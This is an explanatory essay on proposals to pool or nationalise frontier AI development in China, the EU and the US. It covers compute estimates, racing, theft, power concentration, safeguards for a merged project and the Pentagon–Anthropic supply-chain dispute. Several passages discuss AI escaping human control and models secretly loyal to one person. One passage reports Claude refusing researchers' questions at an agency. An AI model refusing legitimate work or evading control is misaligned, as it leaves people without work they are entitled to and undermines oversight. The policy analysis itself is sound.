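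In 2025 the industry ministry published a plan to connect public computing centres under common standards by 2028, so that customers can rent spare capacity anywhere. The plan pools use of the machines without changing who owns them. It should help with small jobs that can run anywhere, but it will help much less with training a frontier model, which needs thousands of similar chips with very fast links between them. Many of the idle centres have only small or mixed collections of chips, which is why China can have empty data centres while its best developers rent chips in Malaysia.

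### Is there a single Chinese AGI project?

At a meeting of the Communist Party's leadership in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for a "new whole-nation system" for AI. The phrase now usually means coordinating companies, universities and laboratories around important bottlenecks, most obviously chips. It sounds like a single national programme because it recalls the state campaigns behind China's atomic bomb and satellites.

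China's published plans suggest that it is not pursuing a single AGI project. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the "AI Plus" policy, which sets targets for AI adoption, such as 70% use of AI agents and similar products by 2027, but doesn't assign anyone to build AGI. The leading developers still compete, and there is no public sign that the state has taken their researchers or chips for a common programme.

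A secret project is possible, but a large one would be hard to supply. Chinese companies together owned only about 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a programme big enough to rival the American frontier developers would have had to take chips from the companies whose models the world can see improving. A small secret project would be much easier to hide. (How the Chinese government would respond to an American merger is a separate question.)

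China has pooled some capital, part of its public computing capacity and much early research. Rival companies still control their own training runs, staff, products and most research decisions, though the state could take much more control if it chose to.

### Europe's AI factories and gigafactories

EU countries have bought supercomputers together since 2018 through a body called EuroHPC. The EU pays part of the cost and the host countries pay most of the rest. An *AI factory* is one of these public supercomputer centres with added AI chips and staff who help start-ups and researchers use them. By October 2025 the EU had selected 19 AI factories in 16 countries, although several did not yet have their new machines.

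The largest computer it had built by then was JUPITER, which opened at Jülich in Germany in September 2025. JUPITER cost about €500 million and has roughly 24,000 Nvidia chips, about an eighth as many as xAI's Colossus had in March 2025. It also has to serve climate scientists, physicists and other users, so no AI developer can use the whole machine for months at a time.

*Gigafactories* are supposed to close this gap. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for four sites with around 100,000 advanced chips each, and in April it raised the number of sites to as many as five. By June it had received 76 expressions of interest, which cost little to submit and did not commit the bidders to build anything. The €20 billion was a target that depended on national governments and private investors. At the end of 2025 the EU had not chosen a site, so its spending on working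 machines was still in the hundreds of millions of euros per site.

Even a finished gigafactory would not be enough to create a European frontier developer, because someone would still have to decide how to divide its computing time. If hundreds of companies each receive a small share, the site will support many useful products but no very large model. If one company, such as France's Mistral AI, gets most of the time, its competitors will reasonably object that their taxes are subsidising a rival.

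### Would a "CERN for AI" work?

The Commission described the gigafactory partnership as "akin to a CERN for AI", a phrase researchers had used for years. Twelve European countries founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 because none of them could afford on its own to build accelerators like the American ones. Member countries together contribute more than a billion Swiss francs a year, each paying roughly in proportion to its national income.

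CERN pools the site, the accelerators and the staff who run them, but not all of the science. Thousands of physicists who use its machines work for universities elsewhere, and the large experiments are collaborations that design and largely pay for their own detectors. Two of them, ATLAS and CMS, deliberately look for many of the same particles with different equipment. Both announced the Higgs boson in July 2012, and each result made the other far more believable. Like the two American weapons laboratories, ATLAS and CMS are rivals inside one publicly funded system. CERN's founding convention also requires it to make its results public and bars it from military work.

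Several proposals go beyond shared computers. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has argued for a European institution with its own researchers that would develop advanced, trustworthy AI.

The comparison between CERN and a European AI laboratory is weakest on money and people. Particle physics discoveries have no commercial market, so physicists had little reason to leave CERN for a better-paid private rival, whereas AI researchers have plenty of reason to leave a public laboratory. CERN's main ring started up in 2008 and physicists expect to use it into the 2040s, but an AI chip falls behind in a few years. To keep replacing its machine, a European laboratory would repeatedly need money from governments that take years to agree on a budget.

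Openness would also be a problem. If the laboratory published everything, American and Chinese companies could use its results and give nothing back, as Celera did with the public genome. If it kept its best models secret, for commercial or safety reasons, it would lose much of the appeal that CERN has for scientists and small member countries.

CERN is a better example to follow for work that no company can sell. This includes tests for dangerous abilities, methods for understanding what happens inside an AI model, and independent attempts to reproduce a developer's claims. Such work would be useful to everyone, and two teams with different methods could check each other, as CERN's ATLAS and CMS teams do. It needs access to powerful models but not necessarily the largest training runs, so Europe could start with the computers it already has.

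For now, the EU has pooled part of the cost of supercomputers and set common rules for using them. Member countries still compete to host the machines, and European developers keep their staff, models and customers separate.

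## Proposals for a single American AGI project

Supporters of a single American project want it to build AGI before China does and keep AGI under control afterwards, with the government running or closely supervising the work. South Korea and the EU have a different reason to consider pooling compute, because their developers have too few chips, while American companies own most of the world's AI compute.

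The government has not adopted any of these proposals. In October 2026 President Trump chose four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", but it has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

### A forecast and a recommendation

"IV. The Project", a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 online essay series *Situational Awareness*, is the best-known forecast of a merger. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the US government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Once officials saw that AI was becoming a decisive weapon, he predicted, the leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. The laboratories might work with the Defense Department much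 as Boeing does, or form a joint venture with the government and the cloud companies, so the researchers would not necessarily work for the Army.

Aschenbrenner thinks a merger would be the least bad option, but he presents it mainly as a prediction. The laboratories had not merged by December 2026, though his forecast period has two years left. Private companies are supplying much of the money he expected Congress to provide.

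In November 2024 the first recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defense secretary to give the project's supplies the top priority rating, DX. That rating would give the government first claim on chips and electrical equipment, but not the power to seize a company. The government could therefore carry out the recommendation with or without merging the companies' research and computing into one programme.

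Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, objected that the commission's report ran to nearly 800 pages without justifying the idea. Nobody had said who would lead the project, whose technical approach would be chosen, whether foreign researchers could take part, or whether the public could use the result. These are still good questions, but some of Ball's other doubts look weaker now. For example, he wondered whether anyone would need data centres costing $100 billion, and the American hyperscalers now invest more than twice that every quarter, though not at a single site.

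Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners, reported that both parties wanted to outcompete China but that neither Congress nor the new administration wanted much regulation. Congress therefore seems more likely to pay AI companies than to take them over.

### Versions that include allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an AI project that would include allied governments as well as companies. It would be modelled on the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and its partners. The partners joined in three tiers, and those that paid more got more of the technology, better chances to bid for work and earlier deliveries. Belfield admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending. The AI project would start with a pilot, grow if that went well, and later absorb the remaining frontier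 projects.

Belfield ranks this idea against two alternatives, with 1 as the best.

| Quality | Private firms | US government alone | US with allies and firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to start a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Unlikely to cause conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

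These rankings are one researcher's judgement, and the rows are not equally important. Still, they weaken the case for a purely American project, because the government alone scores no better than private firms when the rankings are added up.

The allies also have something to bargain with, including ASML's lithography machines and the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the advanced chips. Belfield thinks that if the United States shut its allies out, they could threaten to start a rival project, though he concedes that this would be hard for those that depend on American military protection.

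The United States has shared a strategic technology this way before. In the early 1960s it could have built a global satellite telephone network alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States chose to share one to win over developing countries during the Cold War. In 1964 it founded Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The members paid for the satellites, owned them jointly and had free access to the technical data. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other companies to build it.

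Members voted in proportion to their expected use, measured by telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it. But important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which meant winning over some of the Europeans. If members still disagreed after 60 days, the extra requirement for some decisions fell to 8.5%. That was exactly the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them.

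Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969. The Americans had got a quick deal by promising to renegotiate it later. The new agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped their votes at 40% and ended COMSAT's management of the system. Intelsat was an easier case than AGI because armed forces could run their own satellites, whereas the military and civilian uses of AGI would be much harder to separate.

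The philosopher William MacAskill adapted this model in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would stop frontier training outside the project and pay one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to build the models. The project would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide routine matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

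To stop the United States from keeping the results for itself, every founder would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres, and would hold part of an encrypted copy of the model. These are the boldest parts of the plan and the hardest to rely on, since half of the computing power would be on American soil, where the government would have many chances to disable the switches. The voting rule may also have a gap, because companies could buy shares in the project but would not get votes. If they bought all of the 23% on offer, the United States would hold 52% out of the remaining 77%, or just over two thirds of the votes, and only the founders' rule would restrain it. MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong, and worries that the project would be slow and bureaucratic.

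### How much computing power would a merger add?

Computing power is the easiest benefit of a merger to measure. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much compute the five leading developers had at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | up to about 2 million |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | about 1 million |
| Meta | about 1 million |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million |

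OpenAI's figure is the most certain because the company disclosed its data centres' power capacity. Google DeepMind's is less certain because cloud customers and other services probably used more than half of Google's chips.

If Google DeepMind had the full 2 million, the five together had about 6.35 million, or 3.2 times as much. If DeepMind had only as much as OpenAI, the total was about 3.6 times the largest share. If compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, having *r* times as much gives a head start of ln(*r*)/ln(*g*) years. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so the merged project would reach any given amount of compute ln(3.2)/ln(4) to ln(3.6)/ln(4) years, or about 10 to 11 months, sooner than its largest member would have alone.

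A merger would gain more time if compute grew more slowly. At threefold growth, the same calculation gives a gain of 13 or 14 months. Epoch AI thinks a slowdown is likely within a few years, because OpenAI and Anthropic cannot keep growing faster than the world's supply of chips indefinitely.

Serving customers can reduce the merged project's head start. The estimates include chips that answer users' questions as well as chips that train new models, and the project would inherit every developer's users. If all the developers used the same share of their chips for customers, the project would have fewer chips for research but the same head start. The head start shrinks if the other developers use a larger share for customers than the leader does. Suppose OpenAI and DeepMind have 1.7 million chips each, and OpenAI uses 40% of its compute for customers while the other four developers use 60%.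 The merged project would then have only 2.7 times as much research compute as OpenAI alone, a head start of less than nine months. The project could turn customers away, but it would lose payments that help to fund the chips.

The companies also use different chips. Anthropic had about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Amazon's chips in Indiana, Google designs its own, and xAI mostly used Nvidia's in Memphis. Engineers could not quickly combine these for one enormous training run, so at first the merged project would probably use the extra machines for many separate experiments.

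In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (July 2025), Berg and Ho made a much bolder estimate. They imagined a project that took over most American AI compute, not just the frontier developers' share, and spent up to $244 billion a year, the same share of the economy as NASA at the peak of Apollo. They calculated that by the end of 2027 it could train a model using 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, about 10,000 times as many as OpenAI's GPT-4 needed. This would take about 27 million H100-equivalents and 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. The project would be about two years ahead of the trend, and they attributed about one of those years to consolidation alone, which is close to the result above.

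That forecast is now 17 months old, and private companies have overtaken much of it. The five hyperscalers spent almost as much in the third quarter of 2026 as Berg and Ho's project would have spent in a year. The United States probably had more than 27 million H100-equivalents by the middle of 2026, since the world had about 44 million and most were in America. An Apollo-sized budget would therefore add much less to private spending than it seemed to in 2025. As Berg and Ho cautioned, developers still work up to a very large training run through smaller ones. Each of these takes time, and more chips do not speed up every step.

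### Less racing between firms

Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that competition could push companies to rush through the most dangerous period, when AI systems start doing most of the research on their successors. If a safety test gave a worrying result, a single project could delay its next model by three months without losing customers to another American company. Five competitors would all have to agree to wait, and each would have a reason to break the agreement.

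Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined this and the other main arguments for a merger in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They reply that a government could regulate the race without merging the firms, and that teams inside one project may race each other anyway. Competition can also improve safety, because rivals look for flaws in each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. The American weapons laboratories support the point about finding flaws, since Los Alamos showed that Livermore's X-ray laser would not work. Customers may also reward safer products, but they often can't tell which AI products are safer.

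Supporters of a merger have a better argument, which applies even if nobody rushes. Each additional project raises the chance that someone builds a system that escapes human control, and one such system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. If each of five projects has an independent 10% chance of building one, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The Manhattan Project used several routes because only one had to succeed, but the same arithmetic favours fewer projects when the concern is a single failure.

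As with the routes to the bomb, the arithmetic works only if the risks are independent, and they probably aren't, because the developers use similar methods. A single project might also be riskier than any of the five developers, since no domestic rival would be checking its work and it could train many models, any of which could go wrong. The argument is still serious, especially if one developer is much more careless than the others. A merger would put that developer's chips under someone else's rules, though a strict regulator might do the same.

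### The race with China

A bigger lead over China could make the Americans less hasty, because a country that is well ahead has time to stop and run more tests. The extra 10 months or so of compute would be very useful for this.

Forethought lists several ways in which the United States could lose that gain. China might merge its own developers, try harder to steal American models, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. The merged American project might become bureaucratic and produce fewer new ideas. And if the government had created the project to beat China, its leaders would find it politically hard to pause even when they were far ahead. This last point seems the most persuasive, because a longer lead is only useful if someone is willing to use it.

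The figures on chips give more support to a merger. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies together owned about 1 million H100-equivalents of AI compute, not counting rented or smuggled chips. This was roughly as much as Anthropic used. Forethought accepts that China may not have enough compute to respond. Hyperdimensional quotes an analyst, Dylan Patel, who thought in 2024 that China could build a gigantic data centre in six months because it has so much spare electricity, but China would still need chips to fill it.

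War is a greater concern for Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. A government that expects a rival to gain permanent military dominance has a reason to sabotage or attack the rival's data centres first. They compare an American national project with lightly regulated private firms:

| Risk | National project | Private firms |
|---|---|---|
| Losing control of AI | High | High |
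| Misuse by criminals or terrorists | Low | High |
| War between great powers | High | Medium |
| A lasting tyranny or similar outcome | High | Medium |

On this view, a merger would greatly reduce misuse, because fewer people could obtain dangerous models, but would make war and tyranny more likely. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to frontier development, and they consider both options unacceptably dangerous. Their ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but someone much less worried about extinction could still agree with them about which risks a merger would raise or lower.

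### Protecting models from theft

Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it. Aschenbrenner thinks this alone justifies a government project, because only the state can vet and monitor staff closely enough, defend data centres against physical attack and hold off Chinese intelligence. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not the most capable states.

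A merger would leave one organisation to guard instead of five, so anyone trying to steal a frontier model could no longer pick the worst-defended company. But Forethought points out that the single project would be a more valuable target, so it might face more serious attacks, and sooner. A large enough project could also have more people and buildings to protect than the separate firms had. Without a merger, the government could still give several companies the same security help, or require them all to meet a high standard. Forethought concludes that a merger would probably do more to keep models away from terrorists and small states than from China, which has the skill and a strong motive to steal them.

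A merged project would also have to choose between sharing knowledge and protecting it. It can avoid repeating its members' failed experiments only if researchers tell one another about them. Groves allowed open discussion at Los Alamos for similar reasons, which helped Klaus Fuchs spy. In a merged AI project, one disloyal researcher could learn secrets that five companies now hide from each other. Limiting researchers to the information they need for their own work would reduce the damage but lose much of the benefit of merging. Strict vetting could exclude many of the foreign researchers who now work for American developers.

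### Who would hold the power?

Both sides say they are trying to prevent a dictatorship. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that a company's chief executive should not command superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, just as they should not command the country's nuclear weapons. He thinks such an executive might be able to overthrow the government. He says the American state has courts, elections and officers who are supposed to refuse illegal orders, and that these have worked for a long time, while AI companies' special governance structures collapsed the first time they were tested.

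Critics reply that a merger would remove existing restraints. Competing developers have the expertise to notice if one of them is hiding something, such as a model secretly loyal to one person. They also have to sell good models to stay in business, which gives everyone else access to AI nearly as powerful as the best. A single project could keep its best models for itself. Forethought adds that it would be closer to the government than any one of several firms could be, partly because those firms would all have to deal with the same president. Congress could order the project to license its models to many companies, but a later Congress could change that rule, or the project's leaders might ignore it, and by then no rival would be left to win over its customers.

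Government authority can also rest with one person. Gibbons (2026) points out in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that an American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement. Gibbons worries just as much about chief executives who decide alone to release powerful models. A merger might therefore only replace several people who have too much power with one person who has more.

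Forethought's firmest conclusion is that nobody should be confident a merger would be good. It tentatively thinks a merger would do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power. It says this view could be wrong if the government couldn't secure several firms at once, if regulation failed to slow them down, if China couldn't speed up, or if someone designed a single project with effective checks. The view also depends on how likely people think AI is to escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from this at under 10%. Someone who puts it at 50% could reasonably accept more risk of tyranny from a merger, if merging would make the project more careful.

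Hadshar and Davidson also reject the argument that the government should start a merger early because one is coming anyway. Rising costs will push some developers out, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build, two companies can each afford to build it. The government can get closely involved through contracts without merging the companies. They expect the difference between a well-run and a badly run project to matter more than the number of projects. A central body could, for example, centralise some control by approving every training run that would produce a much more capable model, while the companies kept their chips, staff and secrets.

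### Is AI like the atomic bomb?

The Manhattan Project often comes up in these arguments. Aschenbrenner uses it to show that a government can ignore a technology for years and then move very fast. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Several writers attacked the comparison in autumn 2026.

Gibbons agrees that it is dangerous to let one person make enormous decisions. But a nuclear weapon does its harm when a leader orders its use, whereas much of the harm from AI would come later, when large numbers of people use a released model for crime or sabotage. A merger would not prevent that harm if the project released its models.

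An essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which Minval Politika summarised in Russian, points out that governments can track nuclear materials much more easily than the ingredients of AI. States built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, while private companies build AI for profit and sell it to almost every industry. Belfield sees the tracking problem differently, because many steps in AI chip production involve only one to three companies, while each item that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The two views are compatible, since chips are fairly easy to count but a copied model or a training method can leave the country on a small drive or in somebody's head.

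The historian Adam Tooze (2026) notes in *Against historic normalization* that stopping the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. AI, by contrast, depends on private investors who expect a profit. This matters for any plan to merge the developers so that they can slow down, because a government that paused AI development today would face pressure from lenders and shareholders as well as from generals. A public project might resist this pressure better than a listed company, but only if the government had already compensated the investors or was willing to let them lose money.

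Ball objects in Hyperdimensional that AGI may be more like electricity or the computer than the atomic bomb. Modern armies depend on both, but a secret crash programme would have been a strange way to develop either. He is probably right about most uses of AI. The bomb is a better comparison if AGI arrives suddenly and gives whoever has it first a decisive military advantage, as Aschenbrenner expects.

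### Safeguards for a merged project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes ways to make a government-run project less dangerous but takes no position on whether to merge AI efforts. Many of the proposals are meant to get bad news to the project's leaders quickly. Engineers would report to them at regular intervals, whenever computing power increased by a set amount, and whenever a model showed any of a list of dangerous abilities. AI companies' safety frameworks already contain similar rules. In 2025, OpenAI's framework called for new tests each time "effective compute", which counts better methods as well as more chips, doubled. Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's was a sixfold increase.

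For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The proposal would also let researchers who disagree with their managers about safety stay anonymous by sending a representative to argue for them.

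As a further safeguard, both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. The project would have to show that each new stage was safe before starting it. The team estimating the chance of a catastrophe would be separate from the people responsible for preventing one. Another group would plan for crises such as a stolen model, a foreign attack or an attempt by insiders to seize power. The project would also limit what AI systems could do by themselves when carrying out its research, and develop ways to check whether other countries were keeping to an international agreement.

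The most important safeguard is probably a board of technical experts that Congress has given the legal power to forbid the training of a new model. Without that power, the project's leaders could ignore the board's warnings. Congress would also have to know enough about the project to notice if they ignored the board's decisions, but during the Second World War even the vice president did not know about the atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the project's most senior officials.

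Forethought doubts that any board could restrain a project that had already become much more powerful than everyone else, and suggests giving the project less to do. It could carry out only the initial, most expensive stage of training and the safety tests. Several private companies would then get access to models almost as good as its best, adapt them and compete to sell them. This would avoid some duplicated training, and outsiders would know the models well enough to notice problems. But the project would still have the best model first, and each additional company that could adapt a powerful model would give people another opportunity to steal or misuse it.

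## State influence over AI firms without a merger: contracts, shares and accords in 2026

A government can gain influence over AI developers without merging or buying them. In 2024 the researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke called this *soft nationalisation*. They predicted that the US government would increase its control over the leading developers one policy at a time as its security worries grew, and would take them over only as a last resort.

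They listed 13 groups of policies, which they called levers, and most run from mild to severe. For example, the government might first require developers to report very large training runs, then to get approval for them, then to hold a licence, and might finally ban them. It might also begin by sending an adviser to a firm's management and end by choosing the directors, as it did at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008.

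Cheng and Katzke expected this rather than a new Manhattan Project for three reasons. American officials tend to credit competition for the country's lead in AI, so they would be reluctant to end that competition. A takeover would be very hard because some of the best laboratories are part of giant companies such as Google. And contracts and rules could give the government most of what it wants for much less money and trouble.

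The prediction has held up so far, since the government has not taken over any frontier developer. But it is easy to get right, because almost anything a government does to an AI company could count as pulling a lever. A harder test is whether officials have gained a say over what the companies build and how customers may use it. The Defense Department tried to get such a say from Anthropic.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

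Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025. They then disagreed over how the military could use the company's model, Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted a promise that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States.

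On 3 March 2026, after talks had failed, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The designation let his department drop the company's products and tell contractors not to use them on its contracts. Governments usually reserve such measures for hostile or compromised suppliers. Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the decision in two courts.

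The first law covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that Hegseth could not use this law against Anthropic and permanently blocked that designation. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking out about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

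The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that it covers the risk of "any person" sabotaging a product or adding unwanted functions to it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Hegseth's use of this law. The majority held that a supplier could be a risk without intending harm. It also thought that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, rather than its public statements, had prompted Hegseth's decision.

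The evidence included one occasion when Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and another when Anthropic objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the department feared people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

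The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery. The majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The same is true of nearly every company that supplies an AI model, so the ruling strengthens the department's bargaining position with all of them.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed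 rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts. Contractors have to remove it only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing (Mondaq).

The Defense Department wanted to use Claude without Anthropic's conditions, but gained only the right not to use it. The dispute may have more influence on other developers, who now know what can happen to a company that insists on conditions in a defence contract.

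The government might have more power under the Defense Production Act, which it used to put vaccine makers' orders first. But that law requires companies to accept orders only for things they normally sell, and Anthropic could argue that it has never sold Claude without rules on its use.

### Shares and votes

When a state owns part of a company, the state's influence depends on its share of the votes, which can be very different from the size of its stake.

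In August 2025 the US government agreed to take just under 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, funded entirely by grants it had awarded but not yet paid. It got no seat on the board and promised to vote with the board on most matters. These terms give it no formal power to direct Intel, but they probably understate its influence, because two weeks before the deal President Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign.

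The American government took the opposite approach with US Steel, receiving a single "golden share" when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025. The share pays no dividends, but it lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or cutting promised investment. A government that mainly wanted control over an AI developer would get more of it from one golden share than from a tenth of the developer's ordinary stock, though neither would give officials access to the company's research.

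OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of the company so that citizens can share in the gains from AI (Kalash, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, 2026). The terms are not settled, so it is unclear whether the shares would carry votes. Even if they did, the government would gain little influence, because OpenAI's non-profit foundation has appointed the company's directors since a restructuring in October 2025. Senior Trump administration officials have also held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about buying shares or splitting profits, according to reports cited in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

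Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own 50% of the large AI companies. Half the votes would let the government block almost any shareholder decision, and it would usually win outright because many small shareholders never vote. But half the shares do not always carry half the votes, because some companies have more than one kind of share. The founders of Google and Meta hold shares with ten votes each, so a law would have to specify which kind the public received.

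The Intel and US Steel deals are complete, but US government stakes in AI firms are still only being proposed and discussed. Other countries may take such stakes before the United States does. South Korea plans to buy shares in its frontier project, and Kalash cites reports that India might take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a developer that has used publicly funded computing.

### Should the public own part of the companies?

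The basic argument for public ownership concerns who receives the income from AI. Taxpayers fund much of the science behind it, and governments help developers with contracts, chips and electricity. If AI does much of the work that people are now paid for, a larger share of income will go to its owners, currently a fairly small number of investors. OpenAI itself has proposed a public wealth fund to spread the gains. People who want a stake as large as 50% can also argue that the public should have a say in a technology that could change most people's lives.

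Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, rejects all of this. He sees markets as a way of discovering which ideas work, and thinks a government that part-owned AI companies would end up choosing which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. In his view, small stakes and profit-sharing rest on the same mistaken premise as a full takeover, that AI is too important to leave to competition. He would manage the risks through rules that apply to everyone and raise revenue through broad taxes.

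Thierer's objection is strong against a state that directs research. Japan's Fifth Generation project shows how badly a government can do when it commits to one approach. The objection is weaker against a small non-voting stake, which gives officials no formal power over a company's decisions. Taxes do seem a simpler way to share the gains, but a company that has not yet made a profit pays little tax on profits, even though its shares may already be worth a great deal.

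Kalash takes a position between the two. He favours small public stakes but worries that the state would be the companies' owner, customer, regulator and competition authority at the same time. If a safety rule reduced a company's value by $10 billion, a government with a 5% stake would lose $500 million, while one with the 50% stake in Sanders's plan would lose $5 billion. The larger stake would give the government ten times the financial incentive to regulate the company leniently. AI companies might even welcome a state shareholder as political insurance.

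Kalash proposes that a separate public fund hold the shares, rather than any ministry that regulates or buys AI. The fund would have few or no votes, and any directors it appointed would be independent and have a narrow financial role. The companies would get no immunity from antitrust or liability law, no preference in government purchasing and no promise of a rescue.

The Intel deal already breaks the first of these rules, because the Commerce Department holds the shares and also decides which chips American companies may export. Firewalls also have a drawback. The better they work, the less say a stake gives the public over how companies train and release AI, so a passive stake is mainly a way to share money.

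### Why rivals find it hard to slow down together

The companies could in principle solve some of these problems themselves. In July 2026, senior staff from several leading laboratories signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and called on the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research.

A simplified example shows how that pressure works. Suppose two companies could each pause for three months to test their models. If both pause, each gains $1 billion because there are fewer accidents. If only one pauses, it loses $2 billion of business to the other. Each company does better by carrying on, whether its rival pauses (it gains $2 billion instead of $1 billion) or not (it loses nothing instead of $2 billion), so both carry on and neither gets the $1 billion.

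On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Amodei recognised the legal risk of such discussions and asked the government to mediate them, or at least permit them through "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting.

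Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, making subscriptions worth less. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*) or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal*). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that AI "could kill us all" if private deals between the companies control its safety.

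The plaintiffs will have to prove that there was an agreement. Rivals who say similar things in public on the same day have not necessarily agreed to anything. But if there was an agreement, good intentions may not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Court replied that arguments for less competition should be made to Congress. The 1984 law that protected Sematech would probably not help either, because it covers joint research, not agreements to do less research.

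Amodei's waiver would deal with the legal risk but not change the incentives. In the example above, a company that has promised to pause still makes an extra $1 billion by breaking its promise. A law that fined any company more than $2 billion for carrying on would make both companies pause, without a merger or any need to trust each other.

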